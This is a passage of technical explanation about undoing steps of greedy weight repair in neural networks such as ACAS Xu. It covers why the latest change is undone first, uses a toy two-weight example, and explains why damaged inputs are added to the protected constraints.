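Greedy repair is easy to undo because each step changes one number. A complete record of an ACAS Xu repair needs only the positions of five weights and the five changes. If a test reveals damage, the program can subtract the latest change to restore the previous network exactly.

The safe order is to undo the latest change first. Removing an earlier change while keeping later ones is riskier, because the method chose the later ones with the earlier one in place. In the two-weight repair of the toy point specification, undoing only the change to the weight into h₂ leaves N(1.5) at 0.7, above its upper limit of 0. Both constraints then fail, as they did before the repair.

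After undoing a step, the program must either exclude the weight it changed or add the damaged inputs to the protected constraints. Otherwise the loop would choose the same step again. Adding the inputs is usually better, because it also rules out changes to other weights that would cause the same damage. Those inputs are then part of the specification, so the next test needs new ones.
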